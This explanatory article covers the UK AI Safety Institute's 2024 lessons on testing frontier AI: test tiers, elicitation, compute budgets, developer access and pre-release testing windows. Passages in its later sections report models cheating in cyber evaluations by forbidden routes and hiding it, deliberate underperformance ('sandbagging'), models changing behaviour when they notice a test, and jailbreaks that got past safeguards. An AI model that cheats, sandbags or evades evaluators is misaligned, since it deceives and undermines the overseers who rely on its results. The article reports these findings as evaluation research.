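# "Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems": the UK AI Safety Institute on government testing

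## What the institute published in October 2024, and how it was received

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the part of the British government that tests advanced artificial intelligence for dangerous abilities. On 24 October 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it published a blog post, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, about what it had learned from its first year of testing. The post covers which models a government should test and when, which tests to run, how far to trust the results, and what a tester needs from the company that built the model.

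A frontier AI system is a general-purpose system that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. So far these have mostly been large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and can then answer questions, write code and, with additional software, carry out tasks on a computer. Because the standard rises as the technology improves, a frontier system from 2024 is ordinary by 2026.

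Safeguards are measures that stop users from getting harmful help from an AI system: training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring how people use it. A "jailbreak" is a trick, often just a cleverly worded request, that gets past them. Pre-deployment testing takes place before release, while the developer can still fix a weak safeguard or hold back the model.

### Why the government set it up

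The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had formed earlier in 2023. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a permanent body on 26 October 2023. Donelan (2023), then technology secretary, explained the change in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to Baroness Stowell, on 2 November, the day of the launch. According to Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, the institute took over safety research and evaluations, while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the taskforce's other work of finding uses for AI in public services and building up British capability. The testers therefore had no duty to promote the technology, though they belonged to the same department as the people who did.

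In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. This was a reasonable concern, because the department had only one AI researcher in June 2023, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*. By the time of that report, in May 2024, the institute had hired more than 30 technical researchers.

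The UK launched the institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where eleven countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to work together on safety evaluations. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government presented the institute as Britain's contribution to that agreement. The institute is not a regulator, and it gained access to unreleased models through this kind of cooperation.

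### The record behind the post

In the post's introduction, the institute said that in its first year it had reported results on four large language models, run several pre-deployment tests, signed an agreement with its American counterpart and released its testing software to the public.

In its update of 20 May 2024, AISI reported on five models already in public use, which it anonymised as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The figure of four is wrong, or at least incomplete, and probably comes from the safeguards results, which omit Yellow.

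These May results were the institute's first technical publication. It tested cyber skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into or unscramble something to find a hidden string of text. It took 83 challenges from a competition for high-school students and 12 from one for university students, and wrote ten of its own so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The strongest models solved more than half of the high-school problems. On the university problems, they sometimes worked out what a compiled file did but otherwise made no progress. Scores on the ten private challenges were comparable, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results.

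The institute asked the models more than 600 private, expert-written questions in chemistry and biology and compared their answers with those of people who had doctorates or relevant work experience. The experts could search the web and take up to an hour over each question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. But only two experts answered each basic biology question and only three answered each advanced chemistry question, so "PhD-level" here means the level of a few people.

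The models did much worse when they had to use tools on their own. Two of them completed between 20 and 40 per cent of software jobs that would take an engineer less than an hour. No model finished any of the jobs that could take a person four to twenty hours.

The safeguards were the weakest point. Most models usually refused harmful questions asked outright. When the institute's staff put the same questions through a fixed template or a short series of steps, all four models complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. The attacks did not noticeably lower the models' accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, so a user who broke the safeguards would probably get accurate answers to harmful questions too. If safeguards are this easy to bypass, testers have to know what a model can do without them, and much of the October post follows from that.

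The scores are now out of date. By May 2026 AISI had reported that two models had completed one of its multi-step simulated cyber-attacks from beginning to end.

Outsiders could see far less of the pre-deployment tests. The institute had tested at least one frontier model before release by the spring of 2024, but it published its first detailed report of such a test, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November, almost four weeks after the post. In *Our First Year*, an anniversary piece of 13 November, the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote that it had tested 16 models so far and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies that had cooperated. The May update covered five models, so the institute drew most of its lessons from tests whose results nobody outside could read. It had reason to withhold them, since they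 often contain sensitive material, but readers have to take much of the October post on trust.

The April 2024 agreement with the United States committed the two countries' institutes to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. By November they had carried out several joint exercises.

The Inspect software came out the same month. It is a library for writing and running tests of language models. It handles prompts and long conversations, gives the model tools when a task needs them, and can use a second model to grade the answers. It is open source, so anyone can run or change it. Ilott and Leung wrote that other governments and some leading developers were already using it.

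### From plans to experience

The October post has the same four test methods and the same areas of study as *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), a 9 February statement of the institute's intentions. The methods are automated question sets, experts probing a model by hand, experiments on how much a model helps people with a harmful task, and tests of models that act on their own. The areas are misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and safeguards.

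In February, the institute had little testing of its own to report, so it described demonstrations from the Bletchley summit, which it said had not been intended to present robust research. For one of them, it worked with the security company Trail of Bits to assess whether language models could help a novice carry out a cyber-attack. The findings relied on expert judgement and did not include a comparison with how people perform without a model's help. By October, the institute was developing a baseline for every test, using scores from humans or other models for comparison. The October post also covers practical problems in testing, such as a release date that leaves too little time for checking, or a grading model that misapplies the marking scheme.

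In February the institute wrote that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe", and in October it still thought the science was not yet mature enough for certification.

### The document

The institute published the post as its own view, without naming authors. The post has an introduction, seven numbered parts and a few closing lines, and each part has a question as its heading. The questions are what third-party evaluators (testers independent of the developer, in government or outside it) are for, which systems to test and when, what to test for, which tests suit which purpose, how to make tests robust, how to keep the work secure, and what effective testing requires.

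The institute wrote that the text was "not intended to provide robust recommendations" and that its purpose was "to start a conversation in the open" and to learn from others. The text describes both what staff were already doing, such as writing their tests in Inspect, and what they hoped to do, a distinction that matters to anyone who wants to copy the method. The institute had only begun work on the levels of ability that should trigger action, and it described the scheme for matching effort to risk as its "ideal end state".

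The institute argued that independent testing is worth having even though it cannot certify a model, because it checks what developers claim, helps them repair weak safeguards and keeps governments informed. A government tester should concentrate on the most capable models, test them both before and after release, and design each test around a specific way an ability could lead to real harm. Testing should have three tiers of increasing effort, starting with quick automated tests and moving to slower work by experts where the early results are worrying. The tester should settle the methods and draft the report before the model arrives. It must also work hard to bring out the full extent of a model's abilities, and the institute admitted it had "a long way to go" in doing this. Testers need strict security because they handle both trade secrets and dangerous knowledge. They also depend on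 the developer for a version of the model without its safeguards, conversations with the staff who know it best, and enough time.

### Reception

The post drew little direct response. Whittaker, in *Evaluating frontier AI systems*, summarised it for clients of the law firm Burges Salmon. He described its points as "conversation starters" and quoted the passage on certification at length. That passage would matter to any company hoping to present a government test as proof of safety, because the tests offer no such proof.

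Readers closer to the field focused on other parts of the post. One poster on an AI safety forum copied out part of the introduction and most of the seventh section, which covers access, time and cooperation with developers, and thought the seventh was probably the most important section. The two readings fit their audiences, since companies want to know what they can claim from a test result, while people who run tests want to know what they can ask for.

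The post had little visible effect on research, even on its own subject. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly the same questions as the post's seventh part: how deep an outside tester's access should go, what the developer should disclose, and how long the tester should have. It cites the institute's reports on its test of OpenAI's o1 model but not the October post. The choice makes sense, because a test report contains findings that other researchers can use, while the post has advice and no new data.

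The institute's other publications received more attention. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a survey from the same month as the post, compares the new institutes' work on testing. It credits only the British institute with significant published work, citing the May results and Inspect.

Still, a short list of citations is weak evidence about influence. The institute was in regular contact with developers, and Ilott and Leung counted ten bodies of its kind in an international network that was to meet for the first time that November. Much of this advice may have been passed on in meetings, which citations would not record, but this is conjecture.

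### The institute since then

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference and emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The weapons and cyber-attacks were already at the top of the October 2024 list of testing priorities. The institute's remit still extended beyond people's misuse of AI. In a written statement to Parliament ten days after the announcement, the government promised to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and raised the possibility of risks from the models themselves (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025).

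The institute's testing had grown to cover more than 30 models by December 2025, as it reported in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Until then, it had shared its results mainly within government and with the companies.

The institute's place in government changed in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported the decision on 21 July. According to the UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for the institute moves to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The same reorganisation created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which takes in 10 Downing Street, the core functions of the Cabinet Office and a new AI Taskforce for overall strategy.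 Some accounts therefore place the institute in the new Office, but its own page on the government website, *AI Security Institute*, lists it as part of the Cabinet Office.

Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to set out the institute's role in an act of Parliament. That plan does not appear in the July 2026 fact sheet. At the time of the post, the institute's stated mission was to give governments an empirical understanding of "the safety of frontier AI systems". It is now to give them "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

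## Planning and running the tests

### Choosing systems, risks and thresholds

A tester cannot examine every model, so it first has to decide which ones to test. In its first year, AISI concentrated on models that seemed likely to match or beat the best existing ones at general tasks. The amount of computation used in training is an early clue, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. AISI acknowledged that this approach could miss other risky systems. For example, a small model trained mainly on biology would not stand out.

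A model may also need retesting after release, because its abilities can change. The developer may connect it to web search or let customers train it further, and outsiders may publish better software for running it or a new way past its safeguards. AISI hoped eventually to retest at each of these points.

To judge whether a high score on a coding test means a model is dangerous, testers need an account of how someone could use that skill to cause harm, such as by attacking critical infrastructure, and of what already stops people from doing so. AISI calls this risk modelling and uses it to design the tests. If the likely attacker is a novice, the prompts should read like a novice's, and AISI suggested taking them from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems. The tests should also cover every way the model could help an attacker, because AISI found that performance varied greatly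 between branches of cyber security, so a poor result in one branch does not rule out danger in the others.

Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so testers set a safer task that needs similar skills. They then have to show that the substitute is a good one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives an example. The institute had models write instructions for laboratory procedures, used other models to score the instructions out of ten, and then checked some of them in a real laboratory to see whether the scores were right.

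A capability threshold is a level of ability that should trigger action to reduce risk, such as stronger safeguards. AISI wanted to attach a set of tests to each threshold and define in advance which results would count as crossing it. Otherwise, people who want to release a model, or to stop its release, can argue about where the threshold is after seeing the score. The definition has to include the test conditions as well as a score, because AISI's later work found that the same model can score very differently with more computation or better tools.

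### Four kinds of test

In an automated test, the model answers a large set of questions or works through longer written tasks, and a second model marks the answers using a scheme written by experts. These tests are quick and can cover many subjects, but they do not resemble how people use a model. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from them alone.

Agent tests are automated too, but the model has to act. The tester puts it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, prompts it and helps it recover from errors. AISI uses capture-the-flag challenges heavily, partly because a computer can easily check whether the model has found the hidden text. In 2024 AISI had not decided whether to build more of these narrow tasks or larger, more realistic ones, but it has since built both. One of its simulated networks, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take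 a human expert about 20 hours.

In red teaming, experts probe the model by hand. AISI sometimes gives them a scenario with defined steps, such as a particular crime, and sometimes only a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", to see how far the model can get. Experts can follow up on a strange answer, which a fixed question set doesn't allow. But the work is slow, and the experts usually try each scenario only once, so the results are a poor guide to how often a model would succeed.

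A human uplift study compares people who use the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. Of the four kinds of test, it comes closest to measuring what matters for misuse. In one such study, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for a virology procedure. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times higher for those with a frontier model than for those with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 per cent of the AI group would have. The study also tested only writing the instructions, which is easier than carrying them out.

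Uplift studies take too long to run for every model and every danger. AISI therefore used the studies to find out what level of ability is worrying, and then watched for that level with faster automated tests.

### Three tiers of effort

AISI planned to start with light tests and do more only when the results justified it. Much of the extra work is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can.

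| Tier | When to use it | Work involved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: light | As a quick first check across many areas | Automated tests | A few days to run, or 1 to 2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| 2: standard | When Tier 1 suggests a relevant increase in a dangerous ability over earlier models | Elicitation by hand, new attacks on safeguards, close reading of some results, some red teaming | 1 to 2 weeks |
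| 3: elevated | When abilities have jumped or Tier 2 results are worrying | Full red teaming, possibly a human uplift study | Several weeks |

Only the Tier 1 estimate explicitly includes checking and reporting. Testing a model at all three tiers in turn could easily take more than a month.

The danger in this scheme is a false negative in Tier 1. Suppose a model can do something harmful, but only after testers spend a week working on its prompts and tools. The model fails with Tier 1's standard set-up, so the testers see no cause for concern and never do the work that would have exposed the ability. AISI knew that Tier 1 was inaccurate and unlikely to find a model's best performance, and it listed the reliability of the lower tiers as an open scientific question.

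A false alarm in Tier 1 wastes a week or two, while a false negative ends the investigation, so it makes sense to set the bar for moving up a tier quite low. A tester should also occasionally run the deeper tests on a model that has passed the light ones, since this is the only way to learn how often the light ones miss something. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national institutes that includes AISI, similarly recommends automated tests as a screening tool "alongside periodic human review".

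### Preregistration, baselines and scoring

Time is short once a model arrives, so AISI tries to do most of the work beforehand. Staff write, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they begin setting up the model. AISI calls this preregistration. The plan covers the risk models, tasks, baselines, scoring and analysis, and the kind of headline claims the report will contain. It also includes rules for elicitation, but leaves the final prompts, tools and settings open because staff can tune these only once they have access to the model.

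Researchers in other sciences preregister studies largely to stop themselves from picking the analysis with the most attractive result. AISI's stated reasons were more practical. It wanted to agree on what the report would look like, leave less work for the testing period, and give research directors and outside advisers time to check the plan. Such a plan can also guard against biased analysis, but AISI described an internal process, with no public register where outsiders could compare the plan with the report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now defines preregistration in almost the same words as AISI and considers it best practice.

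A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. According to AISI, people with doctorates or equivalent experience averaged 38 per cent on its biology questions, so a model that gets half of them right scores above the expert average. Human baselines depend on the participants' expertise, how long they have, whether they can use the internet and whether they have a reason to try hard. When comparing models, testers have to decide how much elicitation each should get, because a carefully tuned new model will look better than an untuned old one even if the two are equally capable.

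When a model marks the answers, human experts should also mark a sample to see whether it agrees with them. AISI also recommended partial credit on hard tasks. If a test records only complete success, a model that can do nothing and a model that fails at the last step both score zero, and the next model may cross a threshold without warning. For The Last Ones, AISI counts how many of the 32 steps a model completes.

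### Bringing out a model's full ability

AISI listed five methods of elicitation:

- Prompt engineering: rewriting the instructions, or adding material such as documents and code, until the model does better.
- Adjusting settings, such as "temperature", which controls how much the model's answers vary.
- Fine-tuning: giving the model extra training in the subject of the test, if the developer allows it.
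- Breaking safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer.
- Scaffolding that lets the model use the internet, manage files or check its work.

Without this effort, a test measures what the model does for someone who barely tries. A determined criminal may spend months trying to get more out of the model, and users keep finding new methods after release. AISI aimed to do more elicitation where the likely attacker was skilled and well funded. Even with all five methods, it did not claim to come close to the most such an attacker could get from the model.

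Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If staff try fifty prompts on a set of tasks and report the best prompt's score, some of the improvement will be luck, and some will come from hints that help only with those tasks. Staff can avoid this by tuning prompts on one set of tasks, the development set, and taking the final score from a test set that nobody has used for tuning.

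As a rule of thumb, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. A suite of 100 tasks would leave about 25 for the final score, and if the model passed half of them, the standard error would be about ten percentage points. A tester with a small suite may therefore do better to keep a larger share of tasks for the final score.

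AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, turned these habits into a checklist. Staff choose a baseline, run a pilot, keep test tasks out of the tuning, and report failed attempts as well as successful ones so that colleagues do not repeat the failures. AISI cited research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more computation in training would. If that is typical, a tester who skips elicitation may in effect be testing a much weaker model.

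AISI's own best-documented example is smaller. Staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold of a leading model for cyber tasks, and its success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. The new scaffold also needed only about 13 per cent as many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to reach a 25 per cent success rate. AISI described the gain in one place as a result on the development set, but wrote elsewhere that the tuning had used a "separate" development set. If staff tuned the scaffold and measured the gain on the same tasks, the figure is probably too high. The time is still informative, because two weeks is as long as the whole of Tier 2.

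In the same report, AISI wrote that it might still be underestimating what models can do. It often had no access to fine-tuning, did not give models as much computation as they could use, and did not always build a special scaffold.

### How much computation to allow

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can use on each task. They stop a run that reaches the limit and count it as a failure. In October 2024, AISI did not list computation as a separate elicitation method, although its description of scaffolding included repeated queries. The omission mattered less then, because most models soon got stuck and extra tokens did not help them.

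That had changed by late 2025. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular each tested older and newer models on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and software summarised the earlier work so that the model could keep going. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allow. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

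The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. If a doubling adds three percentage points, a gain of twelve points takes 16 times as many tokens. The cost is still modest for a government. An average run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, so five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 for one model.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, expresses the effect as a change in time horizons. A model's horizon here is the length of task it can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The trend over the previous year was also about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. A government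 that relied on the smaller budget would have underestimated both the models' ability and the speed of progress.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In May 2026, AISI had reported that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. That result is hard to reconcile with a two-hour horizon at the same limit. The longest task in the suite was then 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is probably also longer than any task the models attempted.

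Extra computation helps much more on some tasks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's post, reports results for six models given much larger budgets than usual on five public sets of tasks. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on both advanced mathematics and a broad exam of expert knowledge, though the gains varied widely between models. On two sets of software tasks, where the usual limits are already high, scores rose by 0.3 and 1.3 points. Scores on medical conversations barely rose, even though the budget grew from 16,000 tokens to 10 million.

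The researchers let models submit many answers and counted a run as successful if any of them was right. On the expert exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, but only 9 without it. A hacker gets this kind of feedback by running the code, but someone asking for advice on an unfamiliar subject usually doesn't, so the higher score would exaggerate how much the model could help them.

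A tester should therefore choose the budget and feedback to suit the attacker in the risk model, and report how the score changes as the budget grows. AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. If the threshold were 20 per cent, the budget would decide whether the model crossed it. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one that is still informative. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations is compatible with this approach. It recommends using the strongest credible set-up to find out what a system can do, but keeping the budget fixed for controlled comparisons between systems.

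### Cheating and deliberate underperformance

The October 2024 post offers a remedy for scores that are too high because of tuning, but none for cheating, in which a model gets the answer by a route that the rules forbid, such as looking up the solution online or attacking the testing software. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, AISI used a language model to search the records of its cyber tests for cheating. Every model it examined tried to cheat at least sometimes. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which suggests that training methods matter as well as ability.

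Testers cannot rely on asking a model whether it cheated, because the models did not consistently admit to it and often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. AISI's staff therefore read test records by hand before publishing results, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated the published scores. Testers may not have time for this checking before a release.

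Cheating by a model can make a test result almost meaningless. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It instead judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based on the general trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI.

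A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. More elicitation may not solve this, because the model would be hiding the ability that testers are trying to bring out. AISI confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when told to, and found that its detection methods became less accurate on a more complex task. It also searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no model reasoning about underperforming deliberately, although a few models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. This is mildly reassuring, but the search could only find intentions that the models had written down.

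## Access to the model and time before release

Good test methods are of little use if the developer provides the wrong version of the model or provides it too late. AISI ended its October 2024 post by describing what testers need from developers, and most of it still applies to anyone negotiating a test.

### What a tester needs from the developer

AISI asked for both the version of the model that the developer plans to release and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. If the release version refuses to explain how to grow a virus, a tester cannot tell from that version alone whether the model lacks the knowledge or has been trained not to share it. The helpful-only version lets testers find out what the model knows, but they need the release version to test how well the released product keeps users from getting that knowledge.

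AISI also wanted to be able to switch safeguards on and off. Access to a helpful-only model is not enough for this, because some safeguards, such as filters, sit outside the model and can still block its answers. Without the switch, a tester also cannot tell which safeguard stopped an attack, so the developer might later weaken that safeguard without realizing its importance.

In 2024 a tester could partly make up for missing access by breaking the model's safeguards, often with a simple template. Safeguards are now much harder to break, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows. It is the developer's report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and how they were tested. The two are the same model, but Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted organisations. One contractor spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to attack known software flaws,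 and never got a complete working attack from Fable alone.

When Fable's filters flag a request about hacking, they usually pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filters flagged Anthropic's cyber tests so consistently that Fable scored almost the same as Opus 4.8. A tester with access only to Fable would therefore have been measuring Opus 4.8 instead. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts on part of an outdated Firefox browser, with some of the browser's usual defences missing. AISI has had this kind of access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, which it tested with the cyber safeguards disabled, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

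AISI also asked for access to fine-tuning. Without it, a tester can report that prompts and tools failed to bring out an ability, but cannot rule out that a little extra training would succeed. This matters most when customers can fine-tune the model or the developer plans to let anyone download it, because an attacker could then do that training.

Before and during testing, AISI wanted regular technical discussions with the developer's staff who had the most experience of evaluating the model. These staff know which prompts and tools work well and which safeguards the released version will have. AISI also wanted the developer's internal results, to calibrate its own. Suppose a tester's set-up solves 30 per cent of a set of tasks. On its own, the tester cannot tell whether that is the model's limit or whether badly configured software lowered the score. If the developer reached 60 per cent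 on similar tasks, bad configuration is more likely.

The last request was to protect the tests themselves, for example through a non-logging guarantee, the developer's promise not to record the tester's prompts and the model's answers. If the questions stay in the developer's records, they may end up in training data. A higher score from the next model would then be hard to interpret, because the model might have seen the questions before. Questions about weapons could also reveal what a government knows or worries about.

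Such a promise makes it harder for the developer to watch for misuse, which is a concern when the tester has a model that refuses almost nothing. Charnock and colleagues, for instance, recommend audit trails showing who connected to a developer's servers and what they did. As a compromise, the developer could record accounts, times and the amount of use, but not the content. Secrecy also makes the results harder for the developer to trust or act on. AISI had not yet worked out how much of its method to reveal.

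### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for outside evaluators. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Developer's internal tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, a helpful-only version, versions from earlier in training, filters on or off | General statements about the tests, including any conflicting results | At least 20 business days |
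| 2 | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, the probability of each token, the filters' responses | Detailed methods alongside the reported results | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | The model's full internal calculations, more flexible fine-tuning, direct access to the filters | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Level 1 includes the helpful-only version and the safeguard switch, and Level 2 includes fine-tuning. Meeting AISI's request for internal results also requires at least Level 2, because a general statement that the results agree is not enough to calibrate a score. OpenAI once gave METR such a statement, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict its own. Such confirmation can reveal a large error by the tester, but not a mistake both sides made.

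None of the levels includes a non-logging guarantee or regular technical discussions. On the other hand, the requests in the 2024 post did not include the model's written reasoning, which can help a tester distinguish a refusal from a real failure, or token probabilities, which can save time. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous one-word answer 1 per cent of the time. A tester who can only ask questions needs about 300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, while one who can see the probabilities can read the figure from a single attempt. Token probabilities are less useful for long tasks, where a model can succeed in many different ways.

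Level 3 would let evaluators search the model's internal workings for abilities and deliberate underperformance. Researchers have done this with models that anyone can download, but according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed commercial model.

Developers have reasons to limit access. A criminal could use a helpful-only model, and a leaked record of successful attacks on the safeguards would show others how to repeat them. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Evaluators who work with several developers may accidentally pass know-how from one to another. The developer's staff must also set up the access, supervise it and answer questions, often just before a release.

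Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks. Developers can keep the model on their own servers, give evaluators temporary accounts, have them sign confidentiality agreements and show them the most sensitive documents on site. A single contact person can reduce the burden on other staff. They consider Level 2 "clearly within reach". Their case relies heavily on practice in other industries, where inspectors and auditors routinely see confidential material. The comparison is reasonable for trade secrets but weaker for dangerous knowledge, because a leaked way around a model's safeguards could harm people far beyond the company.

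### How long testers have had

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing windows that developers and testers have disclosed, mostly in system cards. A language model did the research and the author spot-checked it, so the figures need some caution. Many developers disclose no window at all. The table adds Mythos 5.1, from Anthropic's own system card.

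| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | AISI | Access 7 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

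Testers who get access to a model seven days before release may have less than seven days to test it. According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. Testing time can also differ between testers of the same model. For example, AISI's American counterpart had a week with Opus 4.6.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets a much longer standard, treating 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most systemic risks and most kinds of test. Only the GPT-5 test comes close. METR first had access exactly 20 business days before the release, but its testing took three weeks, and miclchen could not establish whether METR kept access until the release. The other tests in the table do not meet even the Level 1 standard for time, however deep the access was.

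For a developer that releases models often, the standard would take up much of the time between releases. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had waited 20 business days for outside tests after finishing the model, the wait would have taken up more than a third of that interval. This gives developers a strong reason to offer testers an unfinished model or little time to test it.

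More information can partly make up for less time. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR had the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. It relied mainly on this material, earlier trends and its knowledge of previous models, and ran only a few tests of its own. That is a sensible use of ten days, but it makes the conclusion depend a good deal on what the developer chose to share.

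### What fits into the time

AISI's three tiers of testing show how tight these windows are. Tier 1 takes 5 to 10 business days, including checking and reporting, and Tier 2 takes another 5 to 10. AISI gave no exact figure for Tier 3, but if it takes three weeks (15 business days), running the three tiers one after another takes 25 to 35 business days.

| Window | What fits if the tiers run in sequence |
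|---|---|
| 3 working days | The Tier 1 tests at best, without full checking and reporting |
| 8 days | A fast Tier 1 with its report, and one day of Tier 2 |
| 20 business days | Tiers 1 and 2 in full; if both are fast, 10 of the 15 days that Tier 3 needs |

The middle row is based on the Opus 4.5 test, which began on Thursday 13 November. If the eight days were calendar days, six of them were working days. With eight working days, testers could run the Tier 1 tests in three days and then complete a fast Tier 2, if they postponed the Tier 1 report.

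Even 20 business days is therefore too short to run all three tiers in sequence. The developer also needs time to act on the results, and is unlikely to repair a safeguard if the report arrives just before release. METR sent its preliminary findings on GPT-5 six days before the release.

Preparation is essential, but it probably saves less time than these figures suggest, because AISI's estimates seem to assume that the tests already exist. Apollo Research, another outside tester, still had to develop the experiments it wanted when it received a first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's release. It expected this to take a long time, so it gave no formal assessment. That was better than publishing a weak result that readers might have found reassuring.

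Running the tiers in parallel saves more time. If experts start on Tiers 2 and 3 on the first day, without waiting for the automated results, all three tiers take only as long as the longest job, which is 15 business days. That leaves five of the 20 days for final checks and discussions with the developer. The drawback is that experts will spend weeks on some models that turn out not to need it, which the tiers are meant to prevent. A tester could limit this by starting early only in areas where the previous model was already close to a threshold. A study with human participants will fit into the 20 days only if the tester has recruited them before the model arrives.

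### Testing an earlier version

AISI was also considering doing most of its testing on a proxy model, an earlier version similar to the one the developer will release. A proxy that arrived six weeks before the final version would give the tester 30 business days, enough for all three tiers unless the first two both run to their full length. Three days with the final version might then be enough to repeat the automated tests and look for changes.

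It is hard to show that the two versions are similar enough. AISI listed this as an open scientific question, along with how to define similarity. The surest check is to run every test on both versions, but that uses up the time the proxy was meant to save. A quick check can easily miss a change. If two versions each answer about half of 100 questions correctly, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a real improvement of ten points could be mistaken for chance. Using the same questions for both reduces the error somewhat.

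Models that score similarly on one test may also score very differently on another. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 found software flaws at almost the same rate, in 78.7 and 79.4 per cent of trials. On the Firefox test, which requires turning known crashes into working attacks, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 98 per cent of the time and Opus 5 only 52 per cent. These are separate releases, and a proxy would probably be closer to its final version than they are to each other. Still, a tester who compared them only on finding flaws would have missed the most important difference between them.

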